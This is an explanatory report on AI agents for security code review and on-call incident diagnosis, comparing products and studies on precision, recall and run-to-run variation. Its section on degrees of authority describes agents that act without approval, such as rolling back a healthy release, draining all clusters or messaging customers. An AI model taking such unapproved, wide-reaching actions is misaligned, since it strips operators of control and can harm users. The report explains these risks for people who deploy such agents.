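# AI agents for security review and on-call incident diagnosis, and the risks of acting on their conclusions in production

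## What do these agents do, and how does a conclusion become an action?

A security review agent is an AI program that reads source code, or a proposed change to it, and reports suspected vulnerabilities, called findings. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. An incident diagnosis agent is an AI program that queries data from a failing live service and states a cause for the failure, called a diagnosis. Vendors sell diagnosis agents as "AI SRE", after site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping live services available and fast.

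Security review agents and incident diagnosis agents both rely on a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In Google's podcast episode *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*, the software engineer Swapnil Haria contrasts an agent with an ordinary algorithm, whose path from input to output a person could work through with pen and paper. An agent has a goal and some tools, such as a log search or a command line, and the model picks the next step after each result. This lets an agent handle a failure that nobody foresaw, but it also makes the agent's steps hard to predict. Both kinds of agent make mistakes often enough to matter.

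### From a code change to an incident

Most teams change a service in small steps. An engineer opens a pull request, a proposed code change that waits for review before anyone merges it into the shared code. The team then deploys the merged code by installing it in production, the machines and software that serve real users. If the new version causes problems, the team can roll back by deploying the previous one again.

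A running service produces telemetry: logs (lines of text that record events), metrics (numbers over time, such as the share of requests that fail) and traces (the path of a single request through several services). Monitoring software fires an alert when a value in the telemetry stays past a threshold for some time. The alert goes to the on-call engineer, the person whose turn it is to respond at any hour. According to Google's *On-Call*, on-call engineers diagnose, mitigate, fix or escalate incidents.

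*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a collection of public incident reports for testing language models, divides an incident into four stages. In detection, monitoring software or a customer notices abnormal behaviour. In triage, engineers judge how serious it is and send it to the right team. Diagnosis, also called root cause analysis (RCA), is the search for the root cause, the fault that started the failure. Mitigation restores service, for instance through a rollback or a restart. Afterwards, many teams write a postmortem, an account of the incident and its contributing causes, and use it to plan repairs meant to prevent a repeat.

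The stages do not always come in that order. Tran and colleagues place mitigation after diagnosis and base it on the root cause. Ramón Llamas, a site reliability engineer in the Google episode, wants to mitigate as early as possible, because users suffer until then, and leaves the root cause for later. Each order makes sense for some failures. If a program slowly uses up its memory, restarting it helps for a while but leaves the defect in the code. So a successful mitigation is weak evidence that the diagnosis behind it was right.

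### How a security review agent reaches a finding

Teams automated security review long before language models. Static analysis, or static application security testing (SAST), inspects code without running it and applies rules that people wrote in advance. A typical rule looks for a path from a source, where untrusted input enters the program, to a sink, where that input could do damage, with no cleaning step in between. According to GitHub's documentation for its analysis tool CodeQL, tracking data inside one function is usually fast and precise, while tracking it through a whole program takes longer and calls for narrower rules.

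This kind of tracing can miss vulnerabilities even when the tool does it correctly. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) gives the example of a web application that redirects users to an address it receives. The application checks the address against a pattern of permitted addresses, decodes it (web addresses can contain encoded characters), and then redirects the user. A static tool can detect that a check takes place, but the check ran on the encoded text, so an attacker may be able to write an address that passes the check and points to a hostile site once decoded. To find the flaw, a reviewer has to reason about whether the check still holds after decoding. Express, a widely used web framework, had a related flaw in 2024, in which malformed addresses could get past common permitted-address checks.

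A security review agent attempts this reasoning. Two current products are OpenAI's Codex Security and Anthropic's Claude Security, which is also available as a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Their makers describe similar steps.

The agent first reads the repository (the stored code with its history) and writes a threat model, a summary of where outside input enters, which parts of the system trust which others, and which components carry the most risk. According to OpenAI's *FAQ*, the team can correct this summary as the system changes. The agent then reviews either the whole repository or only a change. For example, the plugin in Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities* can scan just the changes in a pull request or a single commit (one recorded change). A five-line change may be harmless by itself but dangerous in combination with a function elsewhere, so the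 agent follows the data across files, looks for places where the code does less than its author intended, and lists them as candidate vulnerabilities.

The two products then try to confirm or reject each candidate, using different evidence. In Anthropic's plugin, separate verifier agents analyse every candidate before it enters the report. Codex Security tries to reproduce the vulnerability in a sandbox, an isolated environment that it discards afterwards, and attaches the commands, the output and the success or failure of the attempt. It may extract a small piece of the program and test it with generated inputs. A successful reproduction demonstrates that the flaw exists, while a second reading by a model only provides an argument that it does. *SoK* (Khurana and Jain, 2025), a survey of security agents, makes the same distinction in its exploitation scale, where the lowest level is a plausible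 vulnerability that nobody has triggered and the next requires a harmless demonstration that triggers it.

A failed reproduction is harder to interpret, because the finding may be false or the agent may have failed to build the project. OpenAI keeps such findings in its results with the status "unvalidated" and leaves engineers to assess them.

Finally, the agent reports its findings. In Anthropic's plugin, each finding includes a severity, a confidence level, a scenario for exploiting the flaw and a recommendation. If the user asks for a patch, one agent drafts it in a scratch copy of the code, and another reviews it and runs any tests the project has. The plugin withholds the patch unless the reviewer can vouch that it fixes the flaw, adds no new vulnerability and doesn't otherwise change the code's behaviour. If the code has no tests, the reviewer relies on reading it, and the plugin attaches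 a note to inform the user.

Two measures of the quality of such reports are precision, the share of reported findings that are real, and recall, the share of real vulnerabilities that the agent reports. Suppose a program contains ten vulnerabilities and an agent reports eight findings, of which six are real. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. The two mistaken findings are false positives. Engineers see these and can complain about them, but the report doesn't show them the four vulnerabilities the agent missed. Sandbox validation can raise precision by filtering out false positives. It cannot raise recall because it tests only findings the agent has already flagged, and a verifier that is too strict lowers recall by rejecting real findings.

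Anthropic warns that two scans of the same code can produce different findings, so an empty report doesn't prove that the code is safe. Both companies advise teams to keep running their static analysis, which applies the same rules every time.

### How a diagnosis agent reaches a diagnosis

An outage at iLert, a German company that sells incident-response software, shows how a diagnosis agent works from start to finish. The outage began with a security fix. Birol Yildiz, the company's chief executive, describes it in SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE*. This is a vendor's account, since iLert sells such an agent.

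iLert had hired an outside firm to attack its systems as a test. The testers found that customers could give iLert an address from which to fetch performance figures for a public status page, and that an attacker might use this to make iLert's servers send requests to internal machines. iLert responded with a network policy, a rule about which parts of the system may talk to each other. The rule was too broad. It also cut the service that handled the figures off from its own database, and the figures on customers' status pages stopped updating.

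In Yildiz's example, the agent needs only to be told that customers report metrics are not working. This is vague, because many services in such a company involve metrics. The agent lists the running services, picks candidates by name, and searches their logs for symptoms. It finds a service that cannot reach its database. To learn what changed, it goes through deployment events and merged pull requests, and reads the changed code where a description is unclear. Yildiz argues that no runbook (a written procedure for a known failure) would have covered this case.

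An alert usually starts the agent without a typed prompt. Haria says that in some uses at Google, the agent starts when the alert fires and works during the three or four minutes an engineer needs to reach a desk. It checks whether there was a recent release and whether the new version fails more often than the old one. If it finds no cause, it can still give the engineer a list of causes it has ruled out.

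Ruling out wrong causes is the difficult part. *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team*, by Shan and Ratchford, describes how the monitoring company Datadog's agent, Bits AI SRE, does this. The agent forms several hypotheses and runs a targeted query for each. It drops the hypotheses that the data contradict and splits the supported ones into more specific hypotheses, until it has nothing left to test.

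They arrived at this design after earlier versions failed. In one incident, a message queue was falling behind because of delays in recording which messages the system had already processed. The early agent ran twelve queries, and one revealed the cause, but others returned alarming errors from a neighbouring service. When the model summarised all the results at once, it identified the wrong cause. In another incident, parts of a service kept crashing. The early agent correctly reported that one of them had run out of memory, but this was of little use. The later version traced the memory shortage to a burst of abnormally large messages.

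These cases show that a diagnosis can name the wrong cause or stop at a symptom. Khurana and Jain grade root cause analysis of security incidents on a scale that also fits these cases. From lowest to highest, its levels are a description of symptoms, the faulty component, the exact line or setting responsible, the chain of events from fault to failure, and the general weakness behind it. They also require evidence closure, meaning that the agent has collected the evidence needed to confirm its diagnosis. An agent that blames the latest release because releases often cause outages may be right, but it hasn't confirmed its diagnosis.

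The written diagnosis usually comes with a proposed mitigation. AWS DevOps Agent starts from an alert or a support ticket and, according to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, analyses telemetry, code changes and deployment history before it proposes a plan. The plan contains steps to resolve the incident, check that the fix worked, and reverse a change if it did not. In an AWS demonstration, the agent took about four minutes to trace website errors to a database that was refusing writes after a recent deployment. It named the responsible code change and suggested either more database capacity or a rollback. Microsoft sells a comparable product, Azure SRE Agent.

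### Four degrees of authority

The harm a wrong conclusion can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do with it. Current products give agents one of four levels of authority. Suppose an agent investigating the iLert outage overlooks the network policy and blames an unrelated release from the same day.

| Degree | What the agent does | Effect of blaming the wrong release |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | Writes a finding or a diagnosis | The engineer loses time on a false lead; the service stays as it was |
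| Proposes an action | Adds a specific remedy, which a person carries out | The engineer may roll back a healthy release, after preparing the step by hand |
| Acts after approval | Carries out the remedy once a person agrees | One click rolls back a healthy release |
| Acts alone | Carries out the remedy and reports afterwards | The rollback is over before anyone has read the diagnosis |

If the rollback happens, the status pages stay broken because the network policy is still in place. Users also lose any improvements in the release, and the engineer must investigate a system that has changed since the failure began. An agent needs just read-only access for the two lower degrees, meaning permission to query a system without changing it. At the third degree, the safeguard is a person's judgement, which is subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without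 looking for contrary evidence.

Security review agents mostly stay at the two lower degrees. Neither Codex Security nor Claude Security applies a patch to a team's code unasked, so a false positive at first takes up only the team's reading time. It leads to a needless code change only if someone accepts the patch. However, a report can still affect what gets released. AWS DevOps Agent also reviews code before release, and AWS's *What's new* lists "BLOCK" and "Standard Deployment" among the recommendations its report can contain. If a team routinely follows such recommendations, a false positive delays a sound release and a missed vulnerability reaches users.

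The kind of action matters as much as the agent's degree of authority. An action is reversible if a team can undo it quickly and completely. Yildiz considers a rollback low-risk in most cases, depending on how a team releases its software. His example of a destructive command is dropping a database table, which deletes the table and its data. An action's blast radius is how much of a system, and how many users, it can affect if it is wrong. Llamas, in the Google episode, imagines an agent that decides to drain every cluster at once, taking all traffic away from every group of machines that serves users. Draining one cluster is routine, but draining all of them together leaves nothing to answer requests, even if an engineer can reverse the order soon afterwards.

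Products let teams set these limits in two ways that are easy to confuse. Permissions determine which systems an agent can reach and change, while the approval setting determines whether it must ask before acting. Both applied when a writer for the cloud consultancy Classmethod tested AWS DevOps Agent in August 2026. An operator had to approve every change, and the agent then worked with permissions limited to the approved operations (*I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*).

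Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes the approval setting of Azure SRE Agent. In Review mode, the agent proposes an action, such as a restart that may interrupt service for 30 to 60 seconds, and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it acts and reports afterwards. Review mode covers only operations on Azure infrastructure. Unless the team adds separate rules, the agent can still send an email or post to a team's chat without approval, so a wrong diagnosis can reach colleagues or customers even in Review mode.

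Incident response plans, which govern how the agent handles incidents, now give it more authority by default. In March 2026, an earlier edition of Microsoft's *Run modes* listed Review as the default for these plans, and a global setting capped every plan's autonomy. By October, the plans defaulted to Autonomous, although a newly created agent still had Review as its general fallback. Microsoft nevertheless recommends Review for production incidents, and advises teams to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before letting it act alone on the patterns they always approve. A team that wants Review in production therefore has to check each plan's mode when creating it.

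## How good are security review agents at finding real vulnerabilities?

Security review agents have found hundreds of real vulnerabilities in software that specialists had already tested for years. The best-documented case is Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, published in May 2026, reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 security bugs identified by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had then given only to selected partners. Mozilla rated 180 of the bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger a high-severity bug. The bugs for which Mozilla has published reports include one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month through 2025.

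Mozilla's engineers confirmed the bugs with the help of an automatic check. They had previously tried language models, including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but those models only read the code and reported too many false positives. The newer system gives the model a harness, which is software that supplies its tools and instructions and collects its results. Mozilla's harness lets the model write and run test cases, so suspected bugs that cannot be reproduced are discarded early. Engineers then removed duplicates, judged severity and prepared the fixes, and more than 100 people contributed code.

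The bugs in this count are demonstrated defects, but Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to show that they can be used in an attack. It assigns high severity when a test produces a known type of memory error, assuming that an attacker could exploit it with enough effort. In most cases, an attacker would have to chain several such bugs to take over a user's machine. Mozilla also doesn't report how many suggestions its engineers rejected, so nobody can calculate the model's precision from the 271 bugs. SecurityWeek quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that an elite human researcher could have found any of these bugs. On that view, the model helped by letting Mozilla do more expert-level searching.

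Google Project Zero (2024), the company's vulnerability research team, announced that an agent called Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The SQLite developers fixed it the day they received the report. According to Storyboard18's *Google's AI bug hunter reports 20 new security flaws* (2025), Big Sleep had found and reproduced 20 flaws in open-source programs by August 2025, with a human expert involved in the final verification.

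The figures for Chrome, Google's browser, are larger and harder to interpret. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports 1,072 security fixes in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. By late July the year's total had passed 1,800, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*. But the Chrome security team does not say how many of these bugs its agents found, and outside researchers were also sending more reports. By March 2026 Google had received more than in all of 2025. Google's own agent did find the 13-year-old flaw in SecurityWeek's headline, which would have let an attacker who already controlled one restricted part of the browser read files on the user's computer.

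Another figure from the Chrome team is more relevant to teams that review pull requests. Google also runs Big Sleep and a second agent, CodeMender, every 24 hours on all new code changes. In May 2026, this stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities, one of them critical, from reaching users. The team does not report how many false alarms its developers had to read.

### How many reported findings are real

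Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme for securing important software, covers Mythos Preview, the same model that Mozilla used. The model reported 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By May 2026, six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real, a precision of 90.6%. They agreed with the high or critical rating for only 1,094, or 62.4%, so 28% of the assessed findings were real but less serious than the model claimed.

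The assessors first reproduced each problem, which makes this better evidence than a model's own confidence. But the assessment covers only candidates that the model rated high or critical, and the company doesn't explain how it selected the 1,752. Cloudflare, one of the programme's partners, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare's team considers the rate of false positives better than that of human testers, but gives no figures for the comparison.

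Outsiders have questioned the programme's data. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found it odd that maintainers had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic said that the usual 90-day period for fixing a reported flaw had only begun, and that maintainers were overloaded. A few months later, Patrick Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Of 2,736 entries, maintainers had fixed 202, and 245 were marked as withdrawn. Garrity therefore doubts Anthropic's latest precision figure of 91.4%, and points to the curl project, where one of five reported findings proved to be a vulnerability.

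The ledger doesn't yet show how many of the findings are real. Withdrawals make up 9% of its entries, but 2,096 entries, about three-quarters, are still with maintainers and have no recorded outcome. Garrity compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A team that sorts its work by the agent's severity label would put many minor problems at the top of its list.

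### A test on ordinary web applications

Most teams don't have Mozilla's harness or engineers. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) describes a September 2025 test that is closer to what a developer gets from a coding agent and a simple instruction. Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, ran Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and Codex with OpenAI's o4-mini on 11 large open-source Python web applications, asking for one type of flaw at a time. Its researchers judged all 445 findings by hand and tested most of them against a running application.

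| Type of flaw | What an attacker can do | Claude Code: real / reported | Codex: real / reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass | Get past a login check | 6 / 58 | 5 / 37 |
| Insecure direct object reference (IDOR) | Open someone else's record by changing its identifier | 13 / 59 | 0 / 5 |
| Path traversal | Reach files outside the permitted folder | 5 / 36 | 8 / 17 |
| SQL injection | Slip commands into a database query | 2 / 38 | 0 / 5 |
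| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | Make the server send requests to addresses of the attacker's choice | 8 / 65 | 8 / 23 |
| Cross-site scripting (XSS) | Run a script in another user's browser | 12 / 74 | 0 / 28 |
| All | | 46 / 330 (14%) | 21 / 115 (18%) |

Semgrep calls the percentages true positive rates, which usually means recall, but they measure precision. The researchers could not measure recall because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities these applications contain. About 20 of the 67 real findings were high severity. Claude Code's entire main run cost $114, so the expensive part was sorting the 67 real findings from 378 false ones.

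Both companies have since replaced the models that produced these results. A direct comparison with newer models is difficult because Semgrep withheld the names of the applications until their developers had fixed the flaws. Mythos Preview's 90.6% is not directly comparable because it comes from different software, a different selection of findings and a much more elaborate process. In June 2026, Google Cloud's newsletter *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Chris Betz and Shah, 2026) still put the precision of "naive" AI scanning below 7%, without naming the models or showing the data. If that figure is right, newer models have not made a bare prompt reliable, and much of the gain comes from the checks around the model. Mozilla credits both the better models and the better harness.

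### Independent studies of code review

Independent researchers have mostly tested general code review, of which security is one part. *SWR-Bench* (Zhengran Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025), from a team mainly at Peking University, is the more careful of two recent studies. Its test set contains 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Human reviewers had requested substantial changes in half of them. The researchers removed pull requests whose bugs had escaped the reviewers and needed a later fix. A language model compared each tool's comments with the changes the reviewers had requested, and agreed with human judges about 90% of the time.

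GPT-5 was the newest model in the study. With an open-source review tool called PR-Review, it found 35.9% of the requested changes, at a precision of 14.7%. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For GPT-5 this comes to 20.9%, the best single-run result in the study. On functional problems alone, those that affect what the program does, its recall rose to 65%, but its precision stayed at about 15%, so about 85% of its functional comments were wrong by the study's standard.

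That standard is somewhat harsh, because a valid comment that no human reviewer had made counts as false. Still, when Zeng and colleagues examined 100 false functional comments from PR-Review using Gemini 2.5 Pro, most appeared to be real mistakes. In 48, the tool had ignored surrounding code that made the flagged line safe. For example, it warned that unpacking a variable could cause an error, although the same change defined the variable in a form that was safe to unpack. Another 17 treated any large change as a risk, 16 were too vague to act on, and 13 failed to account for the project's conventions.

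Recall also fell as the number of problems in a pull request grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 38% of the requested changes in pull requests that needed only one, and 9% in those that needed five or more. An agent that has found one serious flaw in a pull request may therefore have missed others.

Kowshik Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied what happened to real pull requests after agents reviewed them. Using a dataset with 19,450 review comments, they analysed 3,109 pull requests written by AI coding agents. Review agents alone had commented on 281 of these. Developers merged 45.2% of the 281, against 68.4% of comparable pull requests that only humans had reviewed. For the 98 that developers had closed without merging, the researchers searched the agents' comments for words that suggest a substantive problem, such as a crash or vulnerability. In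 59 of the 98, fewer than a third of the comments contained such words.

Chowdhury and Ferdous's study supports the claim that much of what review agents wrote on these 98 pull requests did not concern a serious problem. They also take their results as evidence that poor comments lead developers to abandon pull requests, but the data can't show that. People may leave a pull request to the agents because they have lost interest in it, and closing a bad one is a success for review. The researchers also scored comments only on the closed pull requests, so they can't tell whether comments on the merged ones were better.

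### The same agent, run twice

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can take a different path through the code each time it runs. Semgrep's researchers gave Claude Code the same instruction three times on each of three applications. On one application, the runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. On another, only one of the three runs reported a missing permission check in the search function. The researchers suspect that the agent loses details when it summarises a large codebase to fit the amount of text the model can handle at once.

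Zeng and colleagues saw the same variation in pull request reviews. Across five runs with a single model, only 27 of the roughly 950 requested changes appeared every time. To take advantage of this variation, they ran the review several times and had a model merge the reports. With ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, cheap model, recall rose from 13.9% to 30.4% and F1 from 15.3% to 21.9%, which implies precision stayed at about 17%. Most of the benefit came from the first five runs. Google's Chrome team also scans its code repeatedly, partly because results vary between runs.

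Variation between runs causes problems in bug tracking. Many tracking systems assume that a vulnerability is fixed once a scanner stops reporting it. With an agent, the vulnerability may still be there, and the next scan may open a second ticket for it. Variation also makes an agent less reliable as a gate on pull requests, because a developer can sometimes get a clean report by rerunning the check on the same code.

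### Why rare vulnerabilities produce many false findings

Even a good agent can have low precision. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, compares searching for vulnerabilities to testing for a rare disease. When almost everyone is healthy, even a small false positive rate produces more false positives than true ones.

Suppose a company reviews 10,000 code changes, of which 100 contain a vulnerability. Its agent has a recall of 80%, so it flags 80 of the 100. It also has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so it wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 sound changes. The engineers receive 575 findings, of which only 14% are real. The company then adds a second pass, which keeps 95% of the real findings and 10% of the false ones.

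| Stage | Real findings | False findings | Precision | Vulnerabilities missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first pass | 80 | 495 | 14% | 20 |
| After the second pass | 76 | about 50 | about 61% | 24 |

Before any review, the odds that a given change is vulnerable are 1 to 99. The first pass flags 80% of vulnerable changes and 5% of sound ones, a ratio of 16, so the odds for a flagged change are 16 to 99. The second pass keeps real findings 9.5 times as often as false ones, which raises the odds to 152 to 99, a precision of about 61%. To reach 90% precision from the same starting point, the two passes together would have to multiply the odds by 891 instead of 152.

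The type of second pass therefore matters. If the same model rereads its finding, it may repeat the error that produced it. Dolan-Gavitt instead required the model to supply evidence of a successful attack, then checked that evidence with ordinary, non-AI code. Few false findings can pass such a check, so it can multiply the odds that a remaining finding is real many times over. But the second pass also discarded four real vulnerabilities, shown in the last column of the table, and nobody would look at them again if the company dismissed rejected warnings automatically.

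A precision figure from one codebase doesn't carry over to another, because precision depends on the share of changes that are vulnerable. If only 10 of the 10,000 changes in the example were vulnerable, the same first pass would report 8 real findings and about 500 false ones, a precision below 2%. In Zeng and colleagues' results, PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro had a precision of 30% or more on pull requests that needed at least one change, but only 16.7% on the full test set, where half the pull requests needed none. In most companies, the share of changes without a vulnerability is probably far higher than half.

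### Vendors' figures and changing rankings

Three of the precision figures above come from companies with something to sell.

| Published by | What it sells | What it measured | Who judged the findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, September 2025 | A code scanner | Two coding agents with simple instructions | Its own researchers | 14% and 18% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | The model under test and a security agent | Mythos Preview, findings it rated high or critical | Mostly six outside firms working with Anthropic | 90.6% |
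| Betz and Shah, June 2026 | Google's cloud and security services | "Naive" AI scanning, with no models named | Not stated | Under 7% |

Each company published a figure that suits its own interests. Semgrep, which sells static analysis, concludes that agents need static analysis around them. Betz and Shah use the low figure to introduce Mantis, Google's own scanning system, in which other agents review each finding and a sandbox tries to reproduce it, but they don't report its precision. Anthropic's high figure helps promote its model. The figures don't contradict one another, since the low ones are for agents without much checking and the high one is for findings from a model with a full process behind it, but a buyer can't use them to rank products.

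Rankings can change even within one test, depending on which findings are counted. In Semgrep's results, Codex had higher precision than Claude Code, 18% against 14%, but eight of its 21 real findings were path traversal flaws. Without that category, Codex's precision is 13.3% and Claude Code's is 13.9%, so the order reverses. The choice of applications matters just as much. Ten of Claude Code's 13 real IDOR findings came from a single application, where all ten of its reports were correct. On the other ten applications, 3 of its 49 reports were correct. Rankings also varied by category in *SWR-Bench*, where GPT-5 had the best F1 score for all requested changes but Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best for functional ones.

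Many older test sets are also weak because they consist of public programs with well-known flaws, which the models may have read about in training. Semgrep avoided this by using actively maintained applications, but it could not know what the agents missed. To test a vulnerability-hunting harness at its security subsidiary Mandiant, Google Cloud wrote artificial codebases, planted flaws in them and had experts verify the flaws, according to SecurityBrief. This makes recall measurable, but planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than those that developers introduce by accident.

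Mandiant has also published results from real use. Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports that the harness produced tens of thousands of findings in ten months, and that 12 of its discoveries have received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. It also found more than 100 verified high-severity flaws in two days, during an investigation into stolen company code. Neither the total number of findings nor the number of CVEs indicates the harness's precision, because flaws in a company's private code normally receive no CVE number, and a finding may still be waiting for someone to check it.

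### Which flaws agents find well

Agents have done best at finding vulnerabilities that a test can confirm. In a browser written largely in C++, where programmers manage memory by hand, many vulnerabilities cause an illegal memory access that a monitoring tool can detect, so an agent can keep trying until it triggers one. Mozilla found this approach especially useful for sandbox escapes, in which an attacker breaks out of the restricted process that displays a web page. Fuzzing, the older technique of feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and waiting for a crash, rarely finds these. Google's Chrome team still relies on fuzzing for bugs that arise when distant parts of the browser interact or when several seemingly unrelated operations coincide.

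Missing permission checks are another promising area. If nine functions verify that a record belongs to the user and a tenth does not, an agent can notice the difference and copy the check from the other functions. Claude Code proposed fixes of this type in Semgrep's test. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes the company's own agent as very effective at finding authentication bypasses, IDOR flaws and leaked access tokens. In Semgrep's test, however, many of Claude Code's IDOR findings looked correct on reading, and the researchers discovered they were false only by trying them on a running application.

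The 2025 agents did badly at tracing untrusted input through many functions and files. This tracing is the main task in finding SQL injection and cross-site scripting vulnerabilities, and static analysis tools are designed for it. The agents overlooked code that sanitizes input and mistook fixed values for user input.

Some flaws are hard for any reviewer to identify from the code alone, because they depend on information outside it. For example, an expenses program might let every manager open every employee's claims. This access would be a serious leak at one company but intended policy at another, even if the code were identical. Unless somebody has written the rule down, the agent has to guess, and it may report permitted access as a flaw or accept forbidden access because the code looks deliberate.

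Deployment settings raise the same problem. A service without a login check may be safe if only one other program can reach it, but dangerous if it is open to the internet. The flaw that outside testers found at iLert was a server-side request forgery, and the damage it could do depended on which internal machines the server could contact. That is determined by the network configuration, which is often stored apart from the application's code. Two of the questions that Garrity leaves to maintainers are of this type: whether an attacker can reach the affected component, and whether the problem lies outside the boundary that the project promises to defend.

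Google's Chrome team encourages developers to add SECURITY.md files that describe which parts of the program trust which others. A separate critic agent reads these files when it judges a finding. This helps with rules that somebody knows and has recorded. The team also has to keep the files current, because an agent that relies on an outdated trust boundary may reject a real vulnerability.

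## What goes wrong when a security finding is acted on unchecked?

Teams act on a security review agent's output mainly by merging code it did not object to, letting it close warnings from other tools, applying its patches, and sending its findings to maintainers of other software. A wrong conclusion can leave a program vulnerable, break it, or waste hours of someone else's time.

### Merging because the agent reported nothing

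An empty report lowers the probability that a change contains a vulnerability. How far depends mostly on the agent's recall. If the agent flags a share r of vulnerable changes and a share f of sound ones, then for a change it does not flag:

odds of a vulnerability after review = odds before review × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

Suppose 1% of changes are vulnerable and f is 5%. With a recall of 80%, about 0.2% of the unflagged changes are vulnerable. With a recall of 36%, close to GPT-5's result for all requested changes in *SWR-Bench*, the figure is about 0.7%, so the review has removed only a third of the risk, even though the developer sees the same empty report in both cases.

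The risk grows if people read unflagged code less carefully. Suppose a human reviewer catches half of 100 vulnerable changes. If an agent with a recall of 36% also checks every change, and its mistakes are independent of the reviewer's, the two together miss 32. But if the reviewer reads only the changes that the agent flags, at least 64 get through, which is worse than having no agent. Reading only flagged changes helps only if the agent finds more vulnerabilities than the reviewer would alone.

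The figure of 32 is too optimistic if both reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. This is a particular worry when a model reviews code that the same model, or a close relative, wrote. A model that learned an unsafe pattern as normal code may write it and later fail to flag it in review. The coding agent's comments can also mislead the review agent. If a comment wrongly states that another service has already checked the user's permissions, the review agent may treat it as true.

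A direct test would collect vulnerable code from several models and compare how often each model misses flaws in its own code and in the others' code. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) provides only indirect evidence because it concerns false alarms. Three static analysis tools from different makers wrongly flagged the same 710 of 1,325 safe test programs. The paper also examines 59 safe programs that two different AI agents both called vulnerable. Different reviewers can evidently make the same mistakes, but the cause may be difficult code rather than shared training.

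The curl project shows how much a single scan can miss. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations, according to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. In May, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that a scan with Anthropic's Mythos Preview had led to one confirmed flaw. Five months later, one curl release fixed 22 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Stenberg doesn't say how many of the 22 were already in the code in May, so the scan may not have missed them all.

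### Letting an agent dismiss other tools' warnings

Static analysis tools raise many false warnings, and an agent that reads the surrounding code can often see why a warning is wrong. One of Xiong and Zhang's test programs stores user input in a table under one key, then runs a command that contains a fixed value stored under another key. CodeQL and Semgrep both warn of command injection because neither tracks which key the value came from. An agent that notices the keys differ can correctly dismiss the warning.

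Xiong and Zhang compared three open-source agents, Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent, and ran each with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek Chat. Their main test set, the OWASP Benchmark, has 2,740 small Java programs, of which 1,415 contain a deliberate vulnerability and 1,325 are safe. At least one of four static analysis tools raised a warning on 1,303 (98.3%) of the safe programs. The researchers gave each agent the warnings and the code, and asked whether the warnings were real.

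SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 did best, leaving false warnings on 6.3% of the safe programs. The same model left warnings on 23.0% when it had to answer from a single prompt without exploring the code. SWE-agent helped GPT-5 less, lowering its share from 20.4% to 14.1%. DeepSeek Chat did better with the single prompt, at 11.2%, than with any of the agents. In 145 cases, it correctly dismissed a false warning from the single prompt but accepted it when running in SWE-agent. In those cases it had often moved on from the warning to other possible weaknesses, such as error messages that reveal too much.

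The researchers then ran the best combination on the vulnerable programs. It wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities (22.25%), and the rate varied greatly by type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Real cases in the benchmark | Share wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 246 | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 272 | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 126 | 2.4% |
| Cookie that a browser may send unencrypted | 36 | 50.0% |
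| Trust boundary violation (untrusted data stored among trusted data) | 83 | 77.1% |
| Weak cryptography | 130 | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 129 | 84.5% |

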